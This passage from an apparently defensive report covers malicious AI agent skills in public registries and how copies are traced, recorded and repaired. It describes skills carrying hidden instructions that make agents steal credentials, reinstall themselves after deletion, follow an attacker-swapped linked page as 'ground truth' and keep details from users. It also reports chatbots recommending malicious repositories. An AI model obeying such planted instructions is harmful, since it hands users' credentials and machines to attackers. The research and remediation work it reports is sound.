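Registries can unintentionally add more copies. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) covers FakeGit, a long-running campaign that uses copied and invented projects to get people to download malware. Island, which sells a business web browser, found about 7,600 malicious repositories on GitHub. More than 800 posed as skills or as MCP servers, programs that give agents extra tools. Those repositories had more than 600 listings in public registries. One repository can have several listings, so the share of the 800 that reached a registry is unknown.

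Island couldn't tell whether the registries had found the repositories automatically or someone had submitted them. Automatic indexing is plausible, because two other registries studied in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) build their catalogues mainly by crawling public repositories. Neither of those two had a central review process.

In some cases, the registry had copied the project's README, including the attacker's installation instructions and download link. If GitHub removes the repository, the copied text stays on the registry's page until the registry removes it too. In Island's example, the link leads to a file on GitHub, so it would stop working once the repository was gone. But a republished skill with unsafe instructions in its own text would remain dangerous.

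The 7,600 repositories came from about 6,600 GitHub profiles, or slightly more than one repository per profile. Blocking one profile therefore removes very little of the campaign. Some profiles also imitated real developers, in one case with a username that differed by a single character.

One repository imitated awesome-claude-skills, a collection with more than 67,000 stars. The imitation had 63 stars and 18 forks, a difference people would probably notice if they compared the two. Anyone who found only the imitation might mistake it for a small, genuine project.

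Agents can also lead people to these copies. Island asked Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT to find free tools, without giving them any links. Gemini listed a malicious repository first, and ChatGPT recommended the same one as the best place to start. Claude Code recommended a safe repository but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation instructions. In other runs, Claude Code recognised the danger and refused to recommend the malicious repository. Island describes only a few prompts, so its results don't show how often this happens.

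### Removed skills that return under new names

On 2 February 2026, the software security company Snyk found a malicious skill called clawhub in the ClawHub registry, where it had 7,743 downloads. The skill was gone from the registry on 3 February, but later that day Snyk found a renamed version, clawdhub1. The new version had nearly 100 installs by the time Snyk published *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* on 4 February. Snyk attributes both skills to the same account, which apparently could still publish after the first skill was removed.

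A search for the old name would have missed the new skill, so searching for distinctive passages from the removed file is safer.

The name clawhub also appears in Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), which describes a much larger campaign on the same registry. Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 of these to one campaign because they used nearly identical methods. Many also had nearly identical names. For example, 29 were called youtube-summarize followed by five random characters, so removing one left the other 28 available.

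Most of the copies came from a few accounts. *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy CERT, traces 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts. Two of these accounts published 1,067 of the packages (90%). On 31 January, seven accounts published 386. Blocking the largest accounts would have been far more effective here than in FakeGit.

ClawHub's clean-up was incomplete. On 5 February, Antiy CERT could still open 60 malicious packages, which had been downloaded 14,285 times in total. All 60 belonged to one account. Antiy CERT attributes 60 packages in total to that account, so the clean-up apparently missed all of them.

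ClawHub added user reporting and automatically hides any skill that three people report. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish, so an attacker could prepare replacement accounts. SkillReuse searched a different catalogue and found little sign that the ClawHavoc payload had spread through copies there.

### Different counts of malicious skills

Published counts of malicious skills range from dozens to more than a thousand, partly because each team counted something different. Snyk's *ToxicSkills* reports a separate scan of ClawHub in which people reviewed the results before confirming any skill as malicious.

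| Source | What it counted | Malicious | Examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | Skills then on ClawHub | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | Skills found on ClawHub so far | 824 | Over 10,700 | About 8% |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February | Packages that had ever been on ClawHub | 1,184 | Not given | Not given |
| Snyk | Skills on ClawHub with a confirmed payload in their instructions | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% |
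| Liu and colleagues, January | Skills in two other registries with confirmed malicious behaviour | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% |

Antiy CERT's total is higher than Koi's even though Antiy CERT counted 11 days earlier, so growth in the campaign can't explain the difference. Antiy CERT included packages that ClawHub had already removed, and the two companies may also have judged some skills differently.

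OpenSourceMalware updated its report *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) on both 2 and 3 February because attackers kept adding skills. Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender analysis that found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it examined from the platform's first weeks.

These numbers shouldn't be added together, because the companies were often counting the same skills. The companies also counted published skills rather than distinct attacks. Snyk says it counts a malicious skill again if someone republishes it under another name or author. One person with a script can therefore raise the share of malicious skills considerably, as probably happened with the two largest ClawHavoc accounts.

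### Many skills from one template

The dataset from Liu and colleagues gives the clearest view of copies made by a single attacker. It has the same totals as *Do Not Mention This to the User*, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. The researchers built it in three steps:

1. They scanned 98,380 skills for suspicious code and instructions, which left 4,287 candidates.
2. They ran each candidate several times in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. This reduced the list to 762.
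3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 separately and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The researchers attribute 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%) to one actor, who worked from a template. Each imitates a different brand, and together they cover 15 industries. All 85 share 26 identical lines. The attacker adapted the visible parts to each brand but mostly left the hidden manipulation unchanged.

The brand details give each skill a different hash, but a search for the shared lines would find them all. Liu and colleagues suggest that registries could run this check using few resources when someone submits a skill. The check would stop working once the attacker rewrote the template.

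If the 85 skills count as one design, the dataset contains at most 73 separate designs. The real number is lower because the paper also describes smaller groups, including one family spread across three publishers. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), a later study with 131 confirmed malicious skills, also found clusters that shared a method.

One skill in Liu and colleagues' dataset is a near-exact copy of a harmless one. The copy adds three lines to the original 484, and those lines make it malicious.

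The total of 157 is a minimum. The researchers rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that about 2% were attacks their tests had missed. At that rate, there would be about 80 more among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93% of the sample contained code that the tests hadn't triggered, and the paper doesn't establish how much of it was malicious.

The registries removed 147 of the 157 skills within 30 days after the researchers reported them. Removing a listing doesn't necessarily remove the skill from GitHub, and the paper doesn't track what happened to other copies.

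### Evidence from companies that sell protection

AIR Security, Zenity, Island, Snyk, Koi and Antiy all sell security products, so they benefit when the threat looks large, and several used their findings to promote a product. Zenity (2026) announced its research together with AI Total, a free service that tests skills. Koi's report introduces the company's own scanner, and Antiy CERT recommends Antiy's antivirus software.

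There is still good evidence that the campaigns were real. Koi published the names of all 341 skills, Island published its full list of repositories, and Vercel and GitHub removed what Zenity Labs reported. Several competing companies also found malicious skills on ClawHub in the same week. The totals are less certain because they depend on how each company decides which skills are malicious and which belong to the same campaign.

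*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* has mostly university authors, although its first author is at Quantstamp, a blockchain security company. The paper treats the registries' removals as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious. The removals are some evidence of that, but a cautious registry might remove almost anything that security researchers report.

Claims about victims need the most care. Zenity's announcement describes another malicious skill with more than 250,000 installs. The headline on Zenity's product page is that the skill "Reached 250,000 Machines", despite its own researchers' warning about install counts. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* pairs the 1.7 million figure with a headline about victims. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* is more careful, repeating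 the warning and pointing out that Zenity sells agent security.

### Differences from accidental copying

The owner of a flawed copy usually wants it fixed, but if the owner of a malicious skill is the attacker, writing to them is pointless. Someone has to ask the registry or hosting site to remove the skill and then watch for a replacement.

Attackers also edit copies differently from ordinary developers. A developer who adapts a flawed file may delete the unsafe line by chance, so retention can fall as people edit their copies. An attacker changes the name and description but has every reason to keep the payload. Retention among the attacker's copies should therefore stay close to 100%, and a change in the visible text doesn't indicate that a copy is safer.

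Attackers also appear to fake popularity. Five of the TrojanPony repositories had a total of 2,482 stars, and IT之家 reports that researchers suspect the attacker inflated the number. Check Point Research's *From Stars to Upvotes* describes a campaign outside agent skills in which fake accounts probably supplied stars, forks and downloads. Koi's *When Both Marketplaces Fall* found that many of the installs of a group of malicious code-editor extensions were artificial, although a significant share were real. Attackers may also have faked some of the forks and installs in the skill campaigns.

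Some malicious skills are also designed to survive deletion. Zenity found one that contains instructions for the agent to change its standing instructions so that it will reinstall the skill if someone deletes it. Deleting the skill's folder would not be enough, because the unsafe instruction would remain in another file. A flawed skill can also leave unsafe code behind, but it doesn't contain instructions to restore itself.

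A single campaign can include forks made by bots and forks made by unsuspecting developers. Some of the 413 TrojanPony forks, for example, may belong to developers who thought they were saving a useful skill. Those developers need a warning because they may also have installed it, while bots' forks only need to be taken down. A fork's owner, history and other activity can help show who made it. If that remains unclear, reporting the fork to GitHub and warning its owner covers both possibilities.

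## Recording and checking where a copy came from

Clone detection can find a copy but often can't establish where it came from. A record made at the time of copying avoids that problem. Some installers now write one automatically, though it can be incomplete, out of date or false. Files that people paste by hand usually have no record.

### What a useful record contains

A full provenance record has five fields, each with its own use in a repair:

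| Field | Use in a repair |
|---|---|
| Source (repository and path) | Finding the author's correction, and other copies from the same place |
| Version (tag or commit) | Telling whether the copy predates a fix or a takeover |
| Content hash | Checking whether the file has changed since installation |
| Publisher | Deciding whose corrections to trust, and finding other files from a malicious account |
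| Changes since copying | Judging whether the author's correction will fit the edited copy |

Current installers record some information about where a skill came from. `gh skill`, which GitHub (2026) released in April as a public preview, writes the source repository, the version and a hash of the source folder into the metadata at the top of SKILL.md, so the record stays with the skill when someone copies the folder. The Skills CLI, Vercel's installer for skills.sh, keeps one lock file for the whole machine and another in each project. Teams are meant to commit the project lock file with their code. Astro's installer, rosie, also keeps its lock file in the project.

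| Installer | Where the record is | Names a version | What the hash identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gh skill` | In SKILL.md | Yes | The source folder |
| Skills CLI, whole machine | In the user's home directory | No | The source folder |
| Skills CLI, one project | In the project | No | The installed files |
| rosie | In the project | Yes | The source commit |

If the record doesn't include a version, anyone who needs the exact text a user installed has to search the repository's history for files that produce the recorded hash. None of these formats has a field for the user's own edits.

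`gh skill` adds lines to each copied SKILL.md file naming the repository it came from, so anyone can search public SKILL.md files for an unsafe repository's name and find copies, including edited ones. The added lines also change the file's hash, so anyone searching by hash has to remove them first.

### One installation, step by step

Suppose a developer installs a skill that contains the certificate line from the invented rules file. A complete process would have five steps:

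1. Fetch the files. If the developer doesn't name a version, `gh skill` takes the latest tagged release or, if there is none, the current state of the default branch, according to GitHub's *gh skill install*.
2. Hash them. For a project, the Skills CLI sorts the files by path and puts each path and its contents through SHA-256, so renaming a file changes the hash just as editing one does.
3. Write the source and the hash to the lock file or, with `gh skill`, to SKILL.md.
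4. Before the agent next loads the skill, hash the files on disk again and compare the result with the record. A difference means the copy has changed.
5. Ask GitHub for the current hash of the source folder and compare that with the record. A difference means the source has changed, though not necessarily for the better.

The files on disk need their own check, even when an update check is run. According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, the command compares the source folder's current hash with the one written in SKILL.md, so it doesn't detect edits to the copy. If an attacker added a payload to an installed skill and passed the folder on with the recorded hash unchanged, that hash would still match the original source, and the command would treat the copy as up to date.

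The command's `--force` option downloads the original files again and overwrites edited ones, but leaves any extra files in the folder. After an attack, it is safer to delete the whole folder and reinstall the skill from a version known to be clean.

Records can also disappear. If a lock file is in an older format, the Skills CLI erases it when someone runs any command, even one that only lists the installed skills. Anyone investigating a machine should copy the lock file before running the tool.

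### Hashes, signatures and reviews

A matching hash shows that a file is the same as the one somebody hashed earlier. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved that exact file. Neither is evidence that the instructions are safe; only a review can provide that evidence. The rules file with the certificate line would have a valid hash, and its author could have signed it in good faith. It makes sense to store a review's verdict with the hash of the version the reviewer read.

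Skill registries have weak evidence of who published a skill. Holzbauer and colleagues report that the registries ClawHub and SkillsDirectory rely on publishers' GitHub accounts. Skills.sh has no publisher login and adds a skill to its catalogue when someone installs it with the Skills CLI while usage reporting is on. A GitHub account is limited evidence because an attacker may have stolen access to it, as happened in the TrojanPony campaign. A separate signing key would have helped in that case only if the attacker had not obtained it too.

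Ordinary software has established tools for recording and checking where a copy came from. Sigstore is a service for signing software and logging the signatures publicly. SLSA is a set of levels for how well a software producer documents and protects the process of building a program from source code. Neither appears to be a normal part of installing a skill yet. GitHub publishes provenance attestations (signed statements of how it built a program) for its command-line tool, `gh`, but its instructions for installing and updating skills don't mention checking a signature. GitHub also warns that it does not verify skills and that they may contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts.

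Skill authors can turn on immutable releases, which even the repository's administrators can't alter after publication. This protects people who install a particular release if an attacker later takes over the repository. GitHub recommends the setting but doesn't require it.

### Madatha's lock file and component list

Madatha proposes a stricter system for organisations, called Rel(AI)Build. A central registry holds the approved agent definitions and their SHA-256 hashes. When someone installs a definition, the program hashes the download and stops if the result differs from the registry's hash. It also stops if it finds text that looks like a password or key.

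The program then writes a lock file and stamps it:

stamp = HMAC-SHA256(k, L)

Here L is the content of the lock file and k is a key. HMAC is a standard way to combine a key with a hash so that only someone with the key can compute the right stamp. If an attacker changes L without knowing k, the stamp no longer matches.

By default, however, the program derives the key k from the lock file's location on disk, so any other program running under the same user account can work out the key and stamp a forged file. Madatha acknowledges this and claims only that the default detects accidental damage, such as a bad merge. An organisation could in principle use a proper signing key, but the software doesn't support that yet.

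The log of changes has a similar weakness. Madatha calls it "hash-chained", but in the published procedure each line has a hash of only its own contents. Someone could delete a line, or rewrite it and compute a new hash for it, without invalidating the hashes on the other lines.

Madatha also describes a component list for agent configurations, based on a US government agency's minimum contents for ordinary software component lists. Each entry has a supplier, a name, a version, dependencies, a hash, an identifier and a time. An organisation that kept such lists could look up the hash of an unsafe file and find the projects that had installed it, without a clone search. But Madatha also uses the hash as the version, so comparing two entries can show that the versions differ but not which is newer.

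The hash also belongs to the approved definition, which the program converts into the formats of up to seven tools. If someone edits a converted file, the one the agent actually loads, the lock file remains valid. A separate check compares the set of words in a definition, A, with the set in a stored baseline, B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of different words the two files have in common divided by the number that appear in either. Madatha treats a J of 0.80 or more as low risk. If the baseline has 100 different words and someone adds the certificate line, which contains eight new words, J is 100 / 108 = 0.93. J would fall below 0.80 only after 26 new words. Deleting the "not" from "do not turn off certificate checks" would leave J at 1 if "not" also appeared elsewhere in the file. A line-by-line comparison would show both edits.

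Madatha tested the system on 237 agent definitions. It caught all 10 files that Madatha had tampered with, all 15 definitions with excessive permissions and all 20 forbidden commands and paths. Only the first group concerns provenance, and Madatha wrote both the checks and the violations. Madatha says these results give no information about how well the system works in practice. Madatha also describes the design as aligned with SLSA's second build level, which requires a hosted build service that signs its own provenance records. The features listed in support don't include such a service.

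### What the surrounding repository adds

If a record names a skill's source, a reviewer can look at the project around the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues did this in their study of 238,180 skills and narrowed 2,887 flagged cases to 15. For each case, a language model read up to 200 lines from SKILL.md and the README, plus up to 100 lines from each of three other files. About 72% of the skills matched the subject of their repository at least moderately. The check cost about one cent per skill, so a registry could afford to run it regularly.

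The result is better evidence that scanners raise many false alarms than that the remaining skills are safe. Each of the 15 skills fitted its repository, and the repository itself looked suspicious. A malicious skill slipped into an honest project would not fit that description. Copying an entire project, as the Paperclip attacker did, would also surround a malicious skill with convincing code and documentation. The researchers accept that a sophisticated attacker could make a repository look harmless.

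The study also excluded all skills from ClawHub, the registry where the ClawHavoc campaign took place, because they have no GitHub repository to compare. The 0.52% therefore can't be applied to ClawHub. To check the method, two researchers read 18 of the flagged repositories and judged them all harmless. With a sample that small, about 15% of the flagged set could still be malicious.

### Source addresses that change hands

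A recorded source is an address that can change owners. When a GitHub user renames an account, GitHub redirects links from the old address to the new one. Someone else may then be able to register the old username and create a repository with the same name as the original. Registry links and the sources recorded in installed copies would then lead to the new owner's files. GitHub prevents this only for repositories that have passed a certain number of downloads.

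Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many skills were exposed. They registered the abandoned usernames and entered the old repository names to see whether GitHub would accept them, without actually creating the repositories. They found 121 skills that depended on seven vulnerable repositories:

| Registry | Skills | Vulnerable repositories |
|---|---|---|
| skills.sh | 77 | 5 |
| SkillsDirectory | 44 | 2 |

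The skills on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, but one had 2,032. The researchers have kept the usernames so that nobody else can take them.

The true number was probably higher, because the researchers had to register accounts by hand and so tested only repositories with at least five stars. *Plugin4Shell*, from AIR, the company that reported TrojanPony, cites AIR's own earlier finding that 925 skills were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

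An update check offers little protection against a hijack, because the source folder's hash would differ from the recorded one after either a hijack or an honest correction. A signature from the original author would distinguish the two. Registries can also solve the problem by storing the skills themselves, as ClawHub does. The researchers recommended this to the two affected registries.

Web addresses inside a skill can cause the same trouble. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found web addresses used as placeholders that redirected to scams. The addresses appeared in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. The people who wrote the skills and files presumably meant the addresses as examples and didn't consider who might own them.

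### Linked instructions that change after review

In June 2026, AIR published a test of what happens when the owner of a linked page changes it on purpose. According to The Hacker News, AIR created a skill called brand-landingpage, advertised as a way to design web pages with Google's Stitch tool. The skill told the agent to install software by following the documentation at an outside address. AIR owned the address, but at first it led to the real Stitch documentation.

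The skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by skills.sh. A GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars accepted it, and AIR advertised it on Instagram. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody has confirmed that number.

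The method is easier to confirm than the scale. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) read the skill and found no malicious line. The skill instructed the agent to treat the linked documentation as "the ground truth", install whatever was missing and avoid troubling the user with technical details. An honest author might write very similar instructions for new software. The file was still in the public collection on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

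Every field in a provenance record could have been correct throughout this test, because the skill itself never changed. To cover the linked page, the record would also need a hash of that page, and the agent would have to check the page against the hash before following the instructions. A simpler method is to keep a reviewed copy of the documentation in the skill's folder and have the agent read that.

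Since every copy of the skill linked to the same page, a single edit to that page changed what all of them did. Taking the page down would likewise stop that part of the attack in every copy, including those nobody had found, as long as the attacker couldn't get the address back.

### Pinned versions and missed fixes

Pinning means fixing an installation to one version, so later changes to the source don't reach it. It would have protected anyone who reviewed and pinned Paperclip's copied skills on 5 July, six days before the attacker added malicious files to the skills' folders.

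A pin works only if the installer verifies it. In September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell. Four major coding agents requested the pinned version of a plugin (a package of skills and other add-ons) without checking that they had received it, so whoever controlled the source could substitute other code. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for GitHub Copilot when AIR published its findings, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. People who rely on pins should therefore check their agent's version.

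Red Hat (2026) warned in August that updates to Claude Code plugins had neither a pinned version nor a content hash, and that reinstalling a plugin fetched whatever was on the default branch at that moment. AIR's report concerns registries that do pin their plugins, so whether a plugin is pinned probably depends on where the user gets it.

Pins also block corrections. `gh skill update` skips pinned skills and displays a notice, and the user has to remove the pin to get the new version. If all 200 projects in the invented case had pinned the original, none would get the corrected file automatically. Someone repairing copies should look for pins early, because the normal update command will leave a pinned unsafe version in place.

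Automatic updates deliver an attacker's change as readily as an author's correction. A small installer called ski shows the user what has changed before it updates anything. This works well for a correction of one or two lines, but many people will probably approve a long rewrite without reading it. The comparison also won't include any pages the skill links to.

### Who would keep the records

People who copy a file have little reason to record where it came from, because doing so takes effort and is useful only if someone later finds a problem. Developers already leave out other optional information. Madatha found explicit permissions in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, compared with a third of GitHub's workflow files, although the program that searched the agent files was unreliable.

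Records that an installer writes by default are likely to be much more common than handwritten ones. `gh skill` can also add a record to an older copy by asking the user for its source. However, the user may misremember the source, and `gh skill` then downloads the skill again, which may overwrite the user's edits. If a collector has republished a skill, the `--upstream` option installs it from the original source, so that future updates come from there.

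None of this covers the pasted rules file in the invented case, because these tools install skills and a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file isn't a skill. An organisation can require its staff to record where such files came from, and organisations with audit duties have a reason to do so. It can't require the same of strangers who copy its files from a public repository. Authors who expect such copying could put the source address and a version number in the file's text, so that anyone who copies the whole file copies them too. Such a note is useful for finding copies but shouldn't count as proof of who wrote them, because attackers can copy or invent the same details.

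## Notifying holders of copies and getting the fix applied

A list of unsafe copies is useful only if their holders act on it, and many don't know they have a copy. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) distinguishes reporting a new flaw (disclosure) from telling people about a known flaw that remains in existing systems (notification). After an instruction file is corrected, people with earlier copies mostly need notification. The fix already exists, but each holder has to hear about it and apply it.

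### From a list of copies to a checked repair

After the author has corrected the original, the work has eight steps:

1. List the copies, with the repository, path and commit of each.
2. Open each file and confirm that it contains the unsafe part.
3. Find a contact. Look for a security policy first, then for a recently active maintainer.
4. Choose a channel.
5. Send the notice, with the fix in it.
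6. Send one reminder after about two weeks.
7. Check the file again, along with any code the agent wrote while the unsafe part was there.
8. Search for new copies and repeat the process for those.

Each channel has its own strengths and weaknesses:

| Channel | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Private message | Keeps the details from attackers | Many projects list no working address, and spam filters stop some messages |
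| Public issue | Needs no address, and warns other users of the project | Attackers can read it too |
| Pull request | The owner can review and accept a finished fix | It is public and has to fit each copy |
| Registry notice | One notice covers everyone who visits the listing | People who installed the skill earlier may never return to the page |
| Automatic update | The user doesn't have to do anything | It misses pinned copies and copies without a link to the source |

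Only the first three work for a pasted rules file, because no registry or installer knows about it.

### What controlled experiments found

Some people fix a problem without getting a notice, so counting all repairs after a notification campaign exaggerates its effect. Controlled experiments avoid this by comparing people who got a notice with a random group who didn't. The main experiments studied networks and websites, so their percentages may not apply to instruction files.

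For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues (not the team that scanned ClawHub) notified thousands of network operators about industrial systems open to the internet, firewalls with gaps for newer internet addresses, and servers that attackers used to amplify floods of traffic.

A detailed email sent directly to the network's own contact worked best. After two weeks, the share of contacts who had fixed at least one machine was three times as high as in the control group for industrial systems and 2.4 times as high for firewalls, but it was at most 18%. No notice made a measurable difference to the servers used in attacks, perhaps because their operators had already ignored earlier warnings. The firewall comparison is weaker because the team had to warn every owner before another study came out, so it used the repair rate before the notices as its control.

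Notices sent through an intermediary were much less effective. Two days after the firewall notices, 9.8% of contacts who got the detailed email had acted, compared with 3.1% of those whose notice went through a national computer emergency team. Many of the contacts who acted fixed only some of their machines.

For *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites, but only 2,064 (5.8%) demonstrably reached a recipient. About 40% of the owners who read a report fixed the problem. Together, these shares suggest that reading a report led to a repair at only about 2% of the sites. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still exploitable. The team's *Errata Slip* has corrected figures for comparing notification channels.

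The team's second experiment, *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), covered more than 24,000 websites. Some had left their code's history open to the public, and others ran an outdated version of WordPress, a program for managing websites. The ranges in the table cover six versions of the email.

| Result after six weeks | Exposed code history | Outdated WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with a notice | 20–26% | 16–18% |
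| Fixed, without a notice | 13% | 14% |
| Opened the full report | 9–13% | 5–9% |
| Fixed, among those who opened the report | 73–81% | 33–42% |

For WordPress, only one version of the email showed a statistically significant improvement over no notice. Infrequent maintenance seems to be part of the reason. Among WordPress owners who opened the report, those who fixed the problem had last updated their site an average of 60 days earlier, versus 115 days for those who didn't. It therefore makes sense to start with recently active repositories when sending notices about instruction files.

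Spam filters probably stopped many messages. The recorded open rate was about 10% for emails sent to Google's mail servers, compared with 37% for those sent to smaller providers. For exposed code histories, the gap between notified and unnotified sites grew from 7 to 11 percentage points after a first reminder at two weeks, but a second reminder did not widen it further. Li and colleagues sent their only reminder after a month and saw no effect.

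Stock and colleagues also contacted 364 unresponsive sites through letters, phone calls, web forms, social media and email addresses they looked up by hand. This took about 60 hours and led to 19 repairs, or roughly three hours per repair. That effort may be worthwhile for a collection that thousands of people copy from, but it is hardly worthwhile for every copy.

### One copied flaw in 1,756 projects

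*Eradicating the Unseen*, by Jafar Akhoundali and colleagues, describes their campaign to fix a flaw in copied code. The flaw, called path traversal, is in a few lines of JavaScript that create a simple web server. The server adds the path in a visitor's request to the address of the folder it is supposed to publish. Because `..` in a path means the folder above, a visitor who requests `../../etc/passwd` can get out of the public folder and read private files.

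The oldest copy the team found was a snippet posted on GitHub in 2010. Commenters warned about the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but other developers insisted the code was safe. The researchers think these developers had tested it with a browser or a common command-line tool. Either of these removes the `..` before sending the request, but an attacker can use a program that leaves it in. The same pattern appeared in Mozilla's developer documentation, on Stack Overflow and in programming courses.

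The team searched for copies and prepared fixes in five steps:

1. They searched GitHub for files containing the flaw's keywords and found 40,546 projects. The search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so they kept adding words from the files they had already found, which split the results into smaller sets.
2. A program that analyses code without running it marked 8,397 files as vulnerable.
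3. They tried to run each of these files in an isolated environment, and 4,489 started.
4. They attacked the running programs by trying to read a file they had planted outside the public folder. This worked in 1,756 cases.
5. GPT-4 wrote a patch for each project that rejects any request with two dots in a row. The team checked that the program still started, still answered an ordinary request and now resisted the attacks. In all, 1,600 patches passed.

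The team tested each attack before notifying owners, which avoided false alarms but missed some vulnerable projects. When the researchers manually ran 30 popular projects that hadn't started automatically, they found that nine were vulnerable.

The team then notified owners in stages. It wrote privately to 31 very popular projects, and 13 of them (42%) fixed the flaw. In 245 smaller projects, it opened a public issue that gave no details and asked for a private way to talk, and 70 of these projects reacted. If a project was still vulnerable 30 days after the first report, the team sent a pull request with the patch.

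Maintainers accepted 46 of the 433 pull requests offering automated security fixes and wrote their own fix in four more cases, so 11.5% led to a repair. The result for libpng was similar, with 8 of 82 maintainers fixing the flaw after receiving a patch. Evidently, a finished, tested patch isn't enough to get most owners to act. Some who declined said they used the code only for development or no longer maintained the project, and two mistook the report for spam. The higher repair rate for private messages doesn't prove that they work better, because the projects contacted privately may have been more popular, and popular projects usually have more active maintainers.

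Of the 464 projects that received full details, 63 (14%) fixed the flaw. That is 3.6% of all 1,756 vulnerable projects. The team chose not to notify most of the unpopular or inactive ones. It also didn't send patches to forks, although the most popular affected project had more than 5,200. It posted warnings at the original snippet and on two Stack Overflow questions, which may prevent some new copies.

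### Chatbots that reproduced the flaw

Akhoundali and colleagues also tested whether chatbots would write code with the same flaw. They asked each chatbot for a simple file server ten times, which gave 80 answers per test, and attacked the resulting programs.

| Request | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Now make that server secure | 42 of 80 (53%) |
| Write a secure file server | 56 of 80 (70%) |

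The chatbots, which included GPT-3.5, are now old, so these percentages don't describe current models. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the models learned the pattern mainly from GitHub projects or from tutorials.

The result still matters for repair, because correcting every public copy doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. Someone could remove the flaw from a project and get it back the next time they ask an agent for a file server. An unsafe line from a popular instruction file could conceivably return the same way when an agent drafts a new one.

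### Why removal from a registry leaves installed copies

Installing a skill or plugin usually puts a copy on the user's machine. Claude Code, for example, copies a plugin's folder to a local cache, according to Anthropic. Removing the listing for a skill or plugin stops people from finding it there, but installed copies stay unless the agent or installer can also remove them.

According to *Extension runtime security*, when Microsoft verifies a report that an extension for its code editor, VS Code, is malicious, it removes the extension from its marketplace and adds it to a block list. VS Code then automatically uninstalls the extension.

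Microsoft remotely uninstalled a popular VS Code colour theme after researchers reported suspicious code in it. The theme had 3,927,094 installations when Microsoft removed it, according to SC Media's *VS Code theme with nearly 4M installs removed*. TechRadar's *VSCode extensions pulled over security risks* quotes a Microsoft employee as saying that the company had uninstalled the publisher's extensions from every copy of VS Code running them. Remote removal reaches more people than an email campaign could, but a mistaken removal would affect just as many.

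The measures documented for skill registries are weaker. Unit 42 reports that ClawHub removed the malicious skills from early campaigns or marked them as malicious. ClawHub also puts warnings on suspicious listings. For example, it advises people to review the scan results before using *Uninstaller*, a skill for removing OpenClaw that one scanner rated suspicious and another rated benign. Someone who installed the skill earlier would have to return to its page to see the warning. TechRadar reported that after skills.sh removed the copied Paperclip skills, people who had installed them still had to delete them by hand.

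A registry may also have its own copies of a skill. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes a public GitHub repository that serves as a backup of ClawHub. When ClawHub's team removed a malicious skill from the registry, it left the skill in the backup, and people who cloned that repository received it. Anyone who reports a skill should also ask the registry to remove it from any backups.

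Taking down one repository can also leave another attacker's copy online. In August 2026, a developer reported a malicious imitation of a popular skill project, and GitHub removed it six days later. *The one you reported is gone. This one is still up*, by mrveiss, describes how the developer found a second imitation, by a different attacker, the following week. GitHub offers no search by content hash and doesn't index the contents of zip files, where this attacker had put the payload, so the developer compared every repository of the same name with the original.

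### Cleaning up after a malicious file

The owner fixes a flawed file by removing the unsafe instruction and correcting the code the agent wrote while following it. A malicious file may already have stolen passwords or installed other software, so deleting it isn't enough. The payload in the copied Paperclip skills searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys, sent what it found to the attacker and then deleted itself. Its absence from the disk is therefore poor evidence that it never ran.

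Zenity Labs advises people to treat the machine as compromised if the payload ran. If someone only installed the skill, they should investigate, and replace any credentials it could have reached unless they can rule out that it ran. OSV's *MAL-2026-11917* (2026), a warning about a malicious package, gives similar advice and adds that people should replace their credentials from a different computer. A sensible order is:

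1. Find out when the malicious version arrived and whether the agent ran it. Search network logs for connections to the attacker's addresses.
2. From a clean computer, cancel and replace every password and key that the affected machine could reach.
3. Delete the skill, and check other instruction files for lines that would reinstall it.
4. If the attacker may have had full control, erase the machine and set it up again from a clean source.

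Replacing keys on the infected machine could also expose the new keys to the attacker. People who have already deleted the skill also need the notice, because their stolen keys may still work.

### Exposure, spam and broken copies

A public notice can show attackers which projects are vulnerable. Akhoundali and colleagues accepted some of this risk with smaller projects but contacted popular ones privately, because an attack on those could affect many users. Someone repairing flawed instruction files can do the same, sending private messages first and pull requests after a set period, such as 30 days. The unsafe line in an instruction file is already public, but a notice could still lead attackers to code that accepts any certificate. With a malicious skill, the attacker already knows about the payload, so delaying a public notice mainly puts users at risk.

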